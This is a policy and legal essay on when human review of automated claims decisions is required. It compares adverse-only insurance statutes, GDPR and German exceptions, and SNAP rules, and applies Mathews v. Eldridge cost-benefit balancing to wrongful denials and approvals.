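# Where to require human review of automated decisions when wrongful denials and wrongful approvals cost different amounts

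## What does it mean to require human review only of adverse decisions?

Insurers and public agencies use software to decide claims that clerks, caseworkers and nurses once decided on their own. The usual legal safeguard is human review, in which a person looks at the case and can reach a different result. Since 2024, a growing number of American states have required this review only for refusals. An insurer's software may approve a request for treatment by itself, but a clinician has to decide, or at least review, a refusal. Other laws, some decades old, require human review of both approvals and refusals.

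An adverse decision gives someone less than they asked for or takes away something they already have, though many statutes define the term more narrowly. Adverse-only review requires a person to examine adverse decisions but lets the automated system issue approvals without review. Whether this rule is sensible depends on the harm caused by wrongful adverse decisions and wrongful approvals, and on who bears it.

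### Two claims and two errors

Suppose a warehouse worker loses a job and claims unemployment insurance. The state agency's software compares the claim with wage records and the former employer's account of how the job ended. If the software denies the claim because the employer ticked "quit" by mistake, that is a wrongful denial, because the worker was entitled to the money. It would be a wrongful approval if the worker had quit in a way that disqualifies them under state law and the software paid the claim.

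A worker bears nearly all the cost of a wrongful denial, and does so during weeks without a wage. The state's unemployment fund, which employers finance through payroll taxes, initially bears the cost of a wrongful approval. But if the agency discovers the mistake a year later, it can declare an overpayment and demand the money back from the worker, who has probably spent it by then.

Health insurers face the same pair of errors in prior authorization, the approval that many plans require before a patient receives a treatment. A surgeon might request fourteen days in a rehabilitation hospital for a patient with a broken hip. If the patient needs the stay and the plan covers it, a refusal sends the patient home too early or leaves the family with the bill. If the patient would do as well at home, an approval costs the insurer money that it will try to recover through premiums, and the patient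 spends two weeks in an institution unnecessarily. Unlike a public agency, a private insurer can keep what it saves through wrongful refusals, at least in the short run. The insurer can also grant a partial approval, such as seven days or a visiting therapist instead of the hospital, and statutes differ on whether that counts as adverse.

The worker and the patient know they were refused and can dispute it, but someone who is paid in error has little reason to complain. In unemployment insurance, however, the former employer can appeal the grant.

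### Forms of review

"Human review" can mean several quite different arrangements, and a good deal turns on which of them a law creates.

Mandatory review happens before a decision takes effect, even if the person affected does not ask for it or know that the rule exists. Where the law requires it for refusals, the software's refusal of the rehabilitation stay is only a proposal until a clinician has examined the file.

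In reconsideration on request, the refusal already stands, and someone in the same organization looks at it again only if the person asks. An appeal moves the case further from the original decision-maker, to a hearing officer in unemployment insurance or an outside reviewer in health insurance. Both require the person to act, and few do. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) reports figures from the health-policy organization KFF, cited by state senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law: insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021, and customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. The low rate does not prove that the other denials were wrong, but it does mean that a duty to review denials reaches far more people than a right to ask for review.

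In a random audit, investigators re-examine a sample of finished decisions from the beginning, including ones nobody has contested. American unemployment insurance does this through Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *UIPL 11-24*, state agencies select random samples of paid and denied claims every week, and independent state investigators check whether each claimant was properly paid or refused. A 2019 document on omb.report puts the minimum for each state at 150 denials a year on each of three grounds (too little past earnings, the way the job ended, and other eligibility rules), or 450 in all. The department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives procedures for the 2025 samples. An audit will usually come too late to help the worker in the example, and it catches only the errors in its sample. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025) quotes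 the department as saying that the purpose is to find system-wide problems so that the agency can prevent future errors. But an audit covers both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals, and it does not depend on an appeal by the worker or the former employer.

### Laws that reserve refusals to people

The recent insurance statutes require human review of adverse decisions, and what counts as adverse depends on a few verbs. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care if the decision rests even partly on medical necessity, meaning whether the patient needs the treatment by accepted clinical standards. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. "Modify" covers partial approvals, so software may not cut fourteen days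 to seven. "Delay" is harder to apply, because a system that approves the easy cases and passes the rest to a clinician makes the rest wait. The statute limits that wait to five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones, once the insurer has the information it needs.

Under the next sentence of California's text, only a licensed clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", which, read literally, includes an approval. But that sentence refers back to a provision of the same section that lets only a competent clinician "deny or modify" a request, while other plan personnel may approve one. The better reading is probably that software, like those other personnel, may approve requests but not deny them. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats both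 sentences without resolving the ambiguity.

Texas Senate Bill 815 bars reviewers of insurance requests from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The ban took effect on 1 September 2025 and covers plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026. An adverse determination is a finding that care is not medically necessary or appropriate, or is experimental. The definition does not include delays, or refusals made because the contract excludes rehabilitation altogether. The act still allows insurers to use automated systems for administrative support and fraud detection.

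Drafts of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* ranged from a weak bar on automated adverse decisions to a strong one. As introduced, the bill would only have stopped an algorithm from being the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care. Another draft would have forbidden automated systems even to "suggest, recommend" or assist in making an adverse determination. The enacted wording falls between the two, and it is arguable whether a clinician who adopts a machine's recommendation has let the machine make the decision "partly".

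Washington chose the weaker form but was the most explicit about approvals. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) bars AI from being the "sole means used to deny, delay, or modify" care. Algorithms may "process and approve" requests but may not deny care as medically unnecessary without human review. The AI provisions took effect on 11 June 2026, and a re-enacted version with the same wording on this point replaces them on 1 January 2027. The act also requires insurers to treat authorization of a less intensive service as an adverse decision, so the patient in the example could appeal if the insurer offered a visiting therapist in place of the hospital.

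Seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, joining California, Texas, Arizona, Nebraska, Connecticut and Maryland, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Iowa's House File 2635 lets AI do the initial review of a request, but AI can't be the sole basis to "deny, delay, or downgrade" it, according to the National Law Review's summary. Colorado's health-insurance act allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals" but requires a human reviewer for a denial for lack of medical necessity, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes Utah's law as requiring medical judgment independent of the AI's recommendation. Indiana and Illinois have extended the idea from prior authorization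 to downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at the rate for a cheaper service. Alabama fits the group only loosely. Both surveys describe its law as regulating what information the software uses and requiring an annual certification, but neither mentions a human reviewer.

| Law | What software may not do | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | "deny, delay, or modify" care on medical necessity, in whole or in part | 1 January 2025 |
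| Texas SB 815 | make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" | 1 September 2025 (plans from 1 January 2026) |
| Washington SB 5395 | be the sole means to "deny, delay, or modify" care | 11 June 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | be the sole basis to "deny, delay, or downgrade" a request | 1 July 2026 |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | issue a medical-necessity denial without human review | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia | issue an adverse determination without a licensed provider's review and approval | 1 January 2027 |
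| Utah SB 319 | dictate the reviewer's adverse determination | 1 January 2027 |

Public benefits also have an adverse-only rule. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 12-01, Change 2*, issued on 8 January 2021 and still listed as active, reminds states that they may not use automated systems to determine that a claimant was overpaid or committed fraud. Merit staff, meaning public servants hired under civil-service rules, must make those findings. The staffing rule rests on a provision of the Social Security Act that requires states to use methods "reasonably calculated to insure full payment" of benefits when due, so its legal basis is a concern that people might not get their money. The letter also reserves ordinary eligibility determinations, including favourable ones, to merit staff, but that passage is about keeping contractors from making the decisions.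 Only the sentence on fraud and overpayments mentions automated systems, so it is somewhat unclear whether software may grant an uncontested claim.

### Review on request: Colorado's general law

A second Colorado statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), works differently and is much broader. It covers automated decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, according to Dupree's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

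Here a human reviews the decision only after an "adverse outcome", and only if the consumer asks. Adverse outcomes include decisions that deny, terminate or revoke something, and decisions that "materially" reduce or restrict it. They also include worse prices or terms than similar consumers get, if those are likely to limit access materially, so an approval can count if its terms are bad enough. The software's output must also have affected the outcome and been more than a trivial factor. Within thirty days of the decision, the organization must explain the software's role and tell the consumer how to request human review and the correction of wrong data.

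The act's test of "meaningful human review" is stricter than anything in the insurance statutes above. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output", so a clinician who signs machine-drafted refusals without considering that evidence would fail the test.

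The duty to offer such a review, however, applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The act does not define that phrase, set a deadline for finishing the review, or suspend the decision in the meantime. The state attorney general, who alone can enforce these rights, must adopt implementing rules by 1 January 2027, and the National Law Review warned that the final text may arrive close to that date. The attorney general could interpret "commercially reasonable" to excuse only very small firms, or to excuse any firm that makes a high volume of decisions, which is where people are most likely to receive an automated refusal.

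The act treats insurers already subject to Colorado's rules on algorithms as compliant in their insurance business, and most of it does not apply to organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. The surgeon's request would generally fall under the state's separate health-insurance act. The definition of a consequential decision also excludes technology for fraud prevention. Texas exempts fraud detection too, while the Labor Department specifically says that a person must make findings of fraud. These positions are compatible if software only raises a flag and a person makes the finding, but they conflict when an agency stops payment because of the flag.

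### Laws that cover both outcomes

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applicable since 25 May 2018, covers both favorable and adverse decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Granting unemployment benefit has a legal effect, just as refusing it does. The article makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorizes it, and where the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. In practice, much of Article 22 therefore amounts to review on request, and people seldom request review of an approval.

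The word "solely", like "sole basis" in American statutes, might let organisations avoid the rule by adding a token human signature. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score.

SNAP, the American food assistance programme, more firmly requires a person to be responsible for both approvals and denials, though for reasons that had little to do with computers. Under the federal rule in the eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements* (text current to July 2026), state employees hired on merit must conduct the interviews, and volunteers and other outsiders may not "certify SNAP applicants". The USDA Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the programme federally, has explained to states that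 certification includes deciding eligibility and the level of benefits.

The agency has applied this to software. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program -- Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), guidance from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, describes a bot in Georgia that prepares some renewal applications and flags mismatches but cannot certify the household; a merit worker does that. Illinois and New Mexico let bots process periodic reports in which nothing has changed, and send any report with changes to a worker. States need federal approval before they use AI, as opposed to bots. In Texas, when death records perfectly match the case file of a one-person household and list its only member as dead, a bot automatically sends a notice of adverse action. This is the opposite of the insurance laws, because software may start the process of ending a benefit but a person has to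 approve one. The match leaves little to judge, but a mistaken death record would lead to a wrongful denial for someone who is still alive.

This rule may change. On 14 May 2026, the USDA Food and Nutrition Service told states in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* that it was reviewing the merit requirement, and invited them to propose trials in which non-merit personnel certify applicants. Such trials would change which people decide, but would not by themselves hand the decision to software.

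### Germany's exception for claims granted in full

The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers both favourable and adverse outcomes, but Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act makes an exception for favourable ones. Since 25 May 2018, it has let insurers decide claims under an insurance contract by automated means alone if the decision grants the person's request. A motor insurer's software can therefore pay a repair bill in full with no human involved, but this exception does not apply if it pays only 80% of the bill.

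A second, less protective rule in the same section also lets software refuse part of a claim when the insurer applies binding fee schedules for medical treatment. The insurer must then tell the person, no later than in the notice of the decision, that they have the right to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the result. German law therefore requires no review of full grants and review on request for one class of partial refusals, and leaves other insurance decisions to the general rules of Article 22. The German test for skipping review is also easier to apply than the American one, because it is easier to tell whether a person got everything they requested than whether an insurer has modified, downgraded or materially reduced something.

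### The case for adverse-only review, and what tells against it

The most common argument is that a wrongful denial takes rent money or treatment from one identifiable person at a bad moment, while the cost of a wrongful approval usually spreads over a large fund. If people can review only some cases, it seems sensible to start with those where someone may be badly hurt. Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, said in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should have the power to deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm".

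Reviewers' time is also limited, and reviewing only adverse decisions leaves more of it for each case. Insurers are "slammed" with requests, in Orwall's word from the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee* (2026). In public benefits, The Century Foundation's *Can AI Improve America's Unemployment Safety Net* describes states turning to AI to process claims faster while federal funding shrinks. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day and has 100 hours of clinicians' time. Reviewing every request allows six minutes for each, barely enough to open the file. If clinicians review only the 150 requests heading for refusal, they have forty minutes for each.

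Adverse-only review also makes approvals faster. Washington gives insurers up to three days to answer an ordinary electronic request, but software can answer a straightforward one at once. A patient whose request is plainly valid gains nothing by waiting for a clinician to agree. Approve-only automation, in which a system may grant a request by itself but must pass every other case to a person, is attractive because it removes that wait.

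The case for reviewing only adverse decisions depends on wrongful approvals doing little harm, which is not always true. Some approvals endanger the recipient or somebody else. Others seem harmless but can hurt the recipient later, as when the worker in the example receives a demand for repayment. The Labor Department's rule requires human involvement at that later stage, but by then the debt may be real and correctly calculated. A check before the approval might have prevented it.

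A rule of this kind also changes the insurer's incentives. If a refusal takes forty minutes of a physician's time and an approval takes none, the insurer has a reason to approve small doubtful requests, which may be a good result. It has just as much reason to look for outcomes that save money without meeting the statutory definition of a refusal. Texas's narrow definition leaves more of these outcomes available than Colorado's general law does. The insurer can also shorten the review itself, since a quick signature may formally satisfy a "sole basis" statute.

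Finally, reviewers who see only denials learn about only one of the system's two kinds of mistake. Maryland now requires insurers to report their adverse decisions every quarter and say whether AI or other software was involved, but those reports don't capture wrongful approvals. Supporters of adverse-only review can answer that random audits would catch these errors at far lower cost than reviewing every approval, and the unemployment system shows that states can run such audits. The insurance laws are mostly vaguer. California and Washington require insurers to review their tools' performance periodically and let regulators inspect or audit them, but neither law requires anyone to draw a random sample of approvals and decide those cases again.

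## What does Mathews v. Eldridge balancing imply for automated decisions?

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Welfare and disability payments count as property once someone is receiving them, so the rule applies to many of the decisions that agencies now automate. Courts usually decide how much process is required by applying the three-part test that Justice Lewis Powell set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the harm from wrongful decisions against the cost of preventing them. Legislatures face much the same comparison when they choose which automated decisions a person must review, but the *Mathews* test leaves out most of the harm from wrongful approvals.

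### From Goldberg to Eldridge

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Recipients could bring a lawyer, give evidence in person and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official then had to decide based only on the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. The Court worried mainly that someone wrongly cut off might lack "the very means by which to live" while waiting for an appeal. Lawson, Ferguson and Montero point out in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!* that the Court had never before required such formal procedures for a government benefit, and that it gave no general principle for deciding which other programs needed them.

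George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since June 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a Virginia state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. He replied that his back trouble was arthritis of the spine, not a strain, and that the agency already had enough evidence. The payments stopped after July. Eldridge could have asked for reconsideration and later a hearing, but he sued instead, arguing that *Goldberg* required a hearing before benefits ended, and two lower courts agreed.

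The Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to two. Powell's opinion told courts to consider three things:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would take.

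Lawson and colleagues traced this list to the government's brief. The AFL-CIO, the union federation that filed a brief supporting Eldridge, accepted the list as a fair summary of earlier cases.

All three considerations went against Eldridge. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and anyone who wins an appeal gets full back pay, so Powell thought the typical hardship was smaller than in *Goldberg*, though he admitted that people waited more than a year for a hearing decision. Disability cases depend mostly on doctors' reports, which can be judged on paper, whereas welfare cases often depend on whether an official believes a witness. The government would have to pay for the hearings and for benefits to ineligible people while they waited. That money, Powell wrote, "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that the Eldridges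 had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

Powell's contrast between documents and witnesses helps show where human review of automated decisions adds more. The hip patient's request for a rehabilitation stay rests largely on medical records, which software can read. The warehouse worker's claim depends on whether the worker or the former employer is telling the truth about how the job ended, which a ticked box can't settle. A caseworker who can phone them both therefore adds more in the worker's case than in the patient's.

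In the process Powell approved, a physician and a trained disability evaluator decided Eldridge's case, and a federal examiner reviewed their decision. The examiner could send the file back but could not personally reverse the result in Eldridge's favor. *Mathews* therefore establishes that a written process run by people was good enough without a hearing. It does not settle whether software alone may end someone's benefits or whether a person must always decide. An agency that replaces the physician with a model changes the risk of error, so a court would have to assess that risk again.

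Legislatures can require more than the constitutional minimum, and Congress did so after the Court ruled against Eldridge. *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (Kubitschek, 1989) describes a 1983 law that let disability recipients keep their benefits until a judge had ruled after a hearing, which is roughly what Eldridge had asked for. The law was temporary, but Congress had already extended it three times when Kubitschek wrote.

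### Three error rates for one program

The parties in *Mathews* argued over how often the agency got disability cases wrong, and the opinion reports three figures, one in its main text and two in footnote 29. Among people who appealed after losing at reconsideration, 58.6% won. Of all denials, including those never appealed, 12.2% were reversed. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, which took a median of two months. Without them, the reversal rate was 3.3%.

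Suppose the agency issues 1,000 denials and officials later overturn 122 of them, about 89 at reconsideration and 33 at a later stage. If the three percentages all describe the same pool of cases, only about 56 people appealed after reconsideration, and 33 of them won. A lawyer for the recipients would quote the 58.6% success rate among those appeals, and a lawyer for the government would quote the 3.3% of all denials overturned at that stage.

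Powell called the reversal rates relevant but "certainly not controlling", because people could add new evidence at every stage. In fiscal 1973, officials had ordered new medical examinations in roughly 30% to 40% of appealed cases. A reversal after a new examination may mean that the first decision was reasonable given the evidence then on file. Kubitschek adds that the 3.3% reversal rate covered both applicants and people already receiving benefits, although the case concerned only people already receiving them.

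If many denials are reversed only because of fresh evidence from the new examinations, a human reviewer who rereads the same file as the software will miss them. Reversal rates also exclude wrongful denials that nobody appeals, so the 12.2% could understate error as well as overstate it.

### The test as an inequality

Lawson and colleagues argue that the Court never meant the factors to produce answers mechanically. They read the test as a shared language in which lawyers and judges can argue about fairness, and they think later courts misused it by treating it as a decision procedure. Powell's opinion contains no formula, and the factors can settle a case only if something converts them into a common unit, which the opinion doesn't supply.

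Three years before *Mathews*, however, *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner, 1973) had proposed dollars as the unit. It argued that procedure should minimize the sum of the cost of wrong decisions and the direct cost of running the process. The expected cost of error is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would cause. Posner applied this to hearings before government agencies, where a hearing is worth holding if it reduces the expected cost of error by more than the hearing costs.

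For human review of automated decisions, the same reasoning gives:

**error rate × loss per error × share of errors that review corrects > cost of review**

The left side is the expected gain from reviewing one decision. The 12.2% and 3.3% in the table below come from *Mathews*. They describe decisions made by people in the 1970s and are used here as a stand-in for a machine's error rate. Every other input is illustrative.

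| Decisions reviewed | Error rate | Loss per error | Share corrected | Expected gain | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 12.2% | $3,000 | 40% | $146 | $50 |
| Approvals | 2% | $3,000 | 40% | $24 | $50 |
| Denials, ignoring errors fixed at reconsideration | 3.3% | $3,000 | 40% | $40 | $50 |

Reviewing denials passes the test easily and reviewing approvals fails it only because their error rates differ. Both rows use the same loss, the same reviewer and the same cost, so the result doesn't support adverse-only review in general. If the software wrongly approved 12.2% of the claims it approved and wrongly denied only 2% of those it denied, the agency should review approvals and not denials. With these inputs, review is worth its cost whenever the error rate exceeds about 4.2%, for approvals and denials alike. A larger loss lowers that threshold. At $10,000 per wrongful approval,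 a $50 review is worthwhile even at a 2% error rate.

The third row shows how much the result depends on which of the Court's percentages one uses. Neither is quite right here, because the 12.2% row counts the full $3,000 for every error, even one that reconsideration corrects within two months, while the 3.3% row counts nothing for those quick corrections. Suppose the $3,000 builds up evenly over a year's wait, at $250 a month. Then 89 people in every 1,000 lose $500 each and 33 lose $3,000 each, an average of about $144 per denial. Review that catches 40% of this saves $57, barely more than it costs. A quick, well-used reconsideration process therefore weakens the case for mandatory review. The health-insurance appeals described earlier weaken it much less because few people use them.

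Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 2% of the correct decisions they see, and each such mistake also costs $3,000, the $146 gain from reviewing denials falls by about $53, and the review is still worthwhile. For approvals, these mistakes cost about $59, which exceeds the $24 gain, so the review does net harm even before counting the reviewer's pay. When the machine makes fewer errors, reviewers see more correct decisions that they could wrongly overturn.

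The $3,000 also probably should not count equally on both sides. Posner observed that ordinary civil courts treat a dollar wrongly taken from one party as equal to a dollar wrongly withheld from the other. But he allowed that the exchange rate "need not be one to one" when a law exists to compensate people rather than to promote efficiency, as unemployment insurance surely does. If a missing dollar hurts the jobless worker three times as much as it hurts the state's fund, the expected gain from reviewing a denial rises from $146 to $439. Someone has to choose that multiplier, and the only guidance in *Mathews* is Powell's remark that disability recipients usually need their money less than welfare recipients do.

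All these calculations use averages for a whole class of decisions, as *Mathews* did. Powell wrote that due process rules follow the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Software that assigns a probability to each claim would let an agency do the calculation case by case.

### Why the Constitution leaves approvals out

The Constitution protects people against deprivation, so the second factor in *Mathews* is the risk of an "erroneous deprivation". A worker who receives unemployment benefits by mistake has lost nothing and has no due process complaint. Wrongful approvals count only as a cost to the government, namely the benefits paid to ineligible people while they wait for a hearing.

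Due process protects people from whom the government takes something, so it guards against wrongful denials but not wrongful approvals. No court compared the two kinds of error and found wrongful approvals less harmful. *Mathews* is therefore not evidence that approvals don't need review. It shows only that the recipient of an approval has no constitutional claim to review.

A wrongful approval can lead to a deprivation later, when the agency demands the money back. In 2023 a federal appeals court considered Michigan's automated fraud system, which had flagged unemployment claimants for suspected fraud. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluation as Due Process* that the court held the software's internal fraud finding "did not deprive a claimant of property". The deprivation came months or years later, when the state took money after sending notices and offering appeals. On this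 reasoning, an agency may let software flag people without human review as long as it provides adequate process before taking their money. Even if that is good constitutional law, by the time of the notice a claimant may no longer have the pay slips that would have answered the accusation.

### Applicants, private insurers and third parties

Neither of the two people in the running examples has a secure constitutional claim. The warehouse worker is applying for benefits for the first time, whereas Eldridge and the *Goldberg* plaintiffs were already receiving theirs. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the Supreme Court remarked that it had never held that applicants have a protected property interest. Several federal appeals courts have held that they do, at least where the law entitles everyone who meets fixed conditions. The Second Circuit held this in 2005 for applicants for heating assistance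 in New York. The uncertainty matters because much automated benefits work involves sorting new applications. In unemployment insurance, the Social Security Act separately requires states to offer a fair hearing to people whose claims they deny, although the hearing comes after the denial.

The hip patient has an even weaker claim, because the Constitution restrains governments and the insurer is a private company. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers challenged a Pennsylvania law that let workers' compensation insurers withhold payment for medical treatment while an outside reviewer assessed whether it was reasonable and necessary. The workers argued that they should have notice and a chance to respond first. The Supreme Court held that the insurers' decisions to withhold payment were not acts of the state, even though the state had authorized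 and regulated them. It also held that the workers had no property right to payment for a particular treatment until someone had found that treatment reasonable and necessary. Prior authorization works similarly, so a patient refused by a private insurer's algorithm will usually have to rely on statutes like California's or Washington's.

Private insurers that run public programs are a harder case. In 1998 a federal appeals court ruled that private Medicare plans act for the government when they refuse care. In 1999 the Supreme Court set the ruling aside and told the lower court to reconsider in light of *Sullivan*, among other things.

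A decision may also harm people who are not parties to it. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), officials withdrew a nursing home's certification for Medicare and Medicaid, so residents who depended on those programs would have to move. The residents wanted a hearing first, because moving can harm frail people. The Court ruled against them because the officials had acted against the home and had affected its residents only indirectly.

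*O'Bannon* concerned a withdrawal, but its reasoning also applies to approvals. Suppose a state's software wrongly certifies an unsafe home and a resident is hurt there. The state took nothing directly from the resident, so after *O'Bannon* the resident probably could not have demanded human review of the certification on due process grounds. Under the inequality, the resident's injury would count as part of the loss per error. This is where what the Constitution requires differs most from what a full accounting of errors would recommend.

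### What accuracy leaves out

The law professor Jerry Mashaw attacked the test in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, published in 1976, the year of the decision. Mashaw argued that the Court had concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process exists to serve. In Mashaw's view, a narrow concern with accuracy was "unresponsive to the full range of concerns" in the clause, which include dignity. People may reasonably want to be heard, and to understand what officials are doing to them, even when the officials are right.

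Mashaw developed the idea in a 1985 book, which Cass reviewed in *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1986). Mashaw describes *Mathews* as a "model of competence", in which good procedure means keeping the cost of errors low. He found this model too demanding, because judges would need enormous amounts of information about the effects of procedures and how much people value them. And if the question is one of social accounting, legislatures can probably answer it better than courts. Mashaw preferred to start from respect for the individual, which requires transparent, rational and consistent decisions and some opportunity to take part.

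This objection matters more when software makes the decision. If a model denies claims with a 1% error rate, the inequality may not justify review, which would gain only $12 with the illustrative figures above. A claimant might still object that nobody at the agency had considered their case. Dignity is also a reason to treat denials and approvals differently, regardless of error rates, since someone who gets everything they asked for has little need to be heard.

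Appealing to dignity does not avoid the need for balancing, as Mashaw's own book concludes. Claims to respect can conflict, as when holding a hearing out of respect for the claimant conflicts with enforcing a majority-enacted rule out of respect for the voters. There is no obvious way to weigh such claims, and Mashaw admitted to having "no algorithm" for resolving them. He also conceded that judges have no special skill at choosing between them. To Cass, these defects seemed as troubling as those of the model of competence. One could add a fixed sum to the left side of the inequality for the value of being heard, but the amount would be a guess. If it were $40, reviewing denials at a 1% error rate would just about be worth $50.

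Even if one accepts Mashaw's point, the kind of mandatory review in the insurance statutes does little for dignity. A clinician may read the hip patient's file, agree with the software and sign without the patient knowing. Such a review may correct an error, but the patient has not taken part in it. Eldridge, who lost his case, had more opportunity to take part because he received a letter with the tentative decision and reasons, a summary of the evidence and a chance to answer before his payments stopped. A legislature that cared about participation would require a similar letter, whether or not it also required a second reader.

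### Faults that repeat

Unlike a clerk's one-off mistake in reading a form, a program's error is repeated for everyone who ticked the same box. Citron (2008) objected that *Mathews* balancing, which courts apply one case at a time, overlooks this repetition. Ho and colleagues explain the objection: a small change to an automated tool may affect thousands or millions of cases, so a court that considers only the plaintiff's case undervalues the correction.

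Suppose an agency's software issues 200,000 denials a year, and one faulty rule makes 4,000 of them wrong, at a loss of $3,000 each. At that 2% error rate, reviewing a denial costs $50 and has an expected gain of $24, so it fails the cost-benefit test. Reviewing all of them would cost $10 million and prevent $4.8 million of the $12 million in losses. A $200,000 software test that found the faulty rule would prevent all 4,000 errors. A court that compared the $200,000 with one plaintiff's $3,000 loss would reject the best option available.

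Powell's opinion doesn't require courts to make this mistake. He judged the disability program by its overall error rate and added up the cost of hearings for everyone who might ask for one. A judge could add up the benefits of repairing a program in the same way. The mistake comes more from how lawsuits work. In the Michigan litigation, according to Ho and colleagues, the federal plaintiffs could not proceed as a class because the state had treated them in different ways. Four plaintiffs were left, and the agency's supervisors escaped liability because no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Much of the argument concerned the wording of notices, and far less concerned how the agency had designed and supervised its software.

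Citron proposed using quality control to provide some of the protection that hearings and appeals used to provide. Having a reviewer read denials one by one is a poor substitute for quality control, since each file may look plausible alone. A reviewer who sees the same odd refusal thirty times may notice a pattern, but only if someone has asked them to look for patterns and will act on what they report.

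### Does due process require testing the system?

Ho and colleagues go further than Citron and argue that the Constitution already requires agencies to evaluate these systems. Under *Mathews*, courts weigh the risk of an erroneous deprivation. An agency that has never measured its software's errors does not know that risk, so neither the agency nor a court can do the balancing. They conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. Testing would also stop some bad systems before they harmed anyone, which an appeal can't do.

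History gives reason to doubt that individual appeals make a whole program more accurate. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues note that *Goldberg* rested on the premise that court-like rights would improve agencies' accuracy. Agencies adopted such procedures for millions of cases, but accuracy has remained a problem. *Adaptable Due Process* gives some reasons why hearings now protect welfare recipients less than they once did. More recipients have jobs and must miss work to attend, legal aid has shrunk, and automated eligibility decisions are hard to challenge. These changes may require courts to weigh the *Mathews* factors again.

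The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, shows that such evaluation is practical. Ho and colleagues report that Congress's auditors began testing the agency's telephone help line in the late 1970s and found about 87% of its answers correct. The IRS disliked the auditors' methods and built its own system of test calls in 1988. In 1989 it tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers, and early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy. But the auditors noticed that nobody had checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all, and the White House budget office withheld further money until the IRS had tested it better. By 2023 the agency reported that 90.4% of its answers on tax law were correct. Anyone who wants to know whether human reviewers improve automated decisions must likewise measure the person and the software together.

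The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the leading cases have not ordered agencies to evaluate whole systems. In *Mathews* itself, Powell thought the statistics unsatisfactory but still upheld the procedures, and he gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgment that the procedures were fair. A court that followed this closely could accept an agency's assurance that its software works. Ho and colleagues would in effect make the agency bear the consequences of not knowing whether its software works, a sensible but probably new rule.

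A requirement to evaluate might also discourage agencies from replacing processes that are even worse. Ho and colleagues raise this problem themselves when discussing a parallel argument from administrative law. They note that agencies seldom measure how often their human staff are wrong, so testing only the software would favor the status quo. Their example is Missouri, where the food-assistance agency required applicants to be interviewed by staff but had too few staff to interview them all, so many were wrongly denied benefits for not having had an interview. In 2024 a federal court ordered monitoring of the agency's performance.

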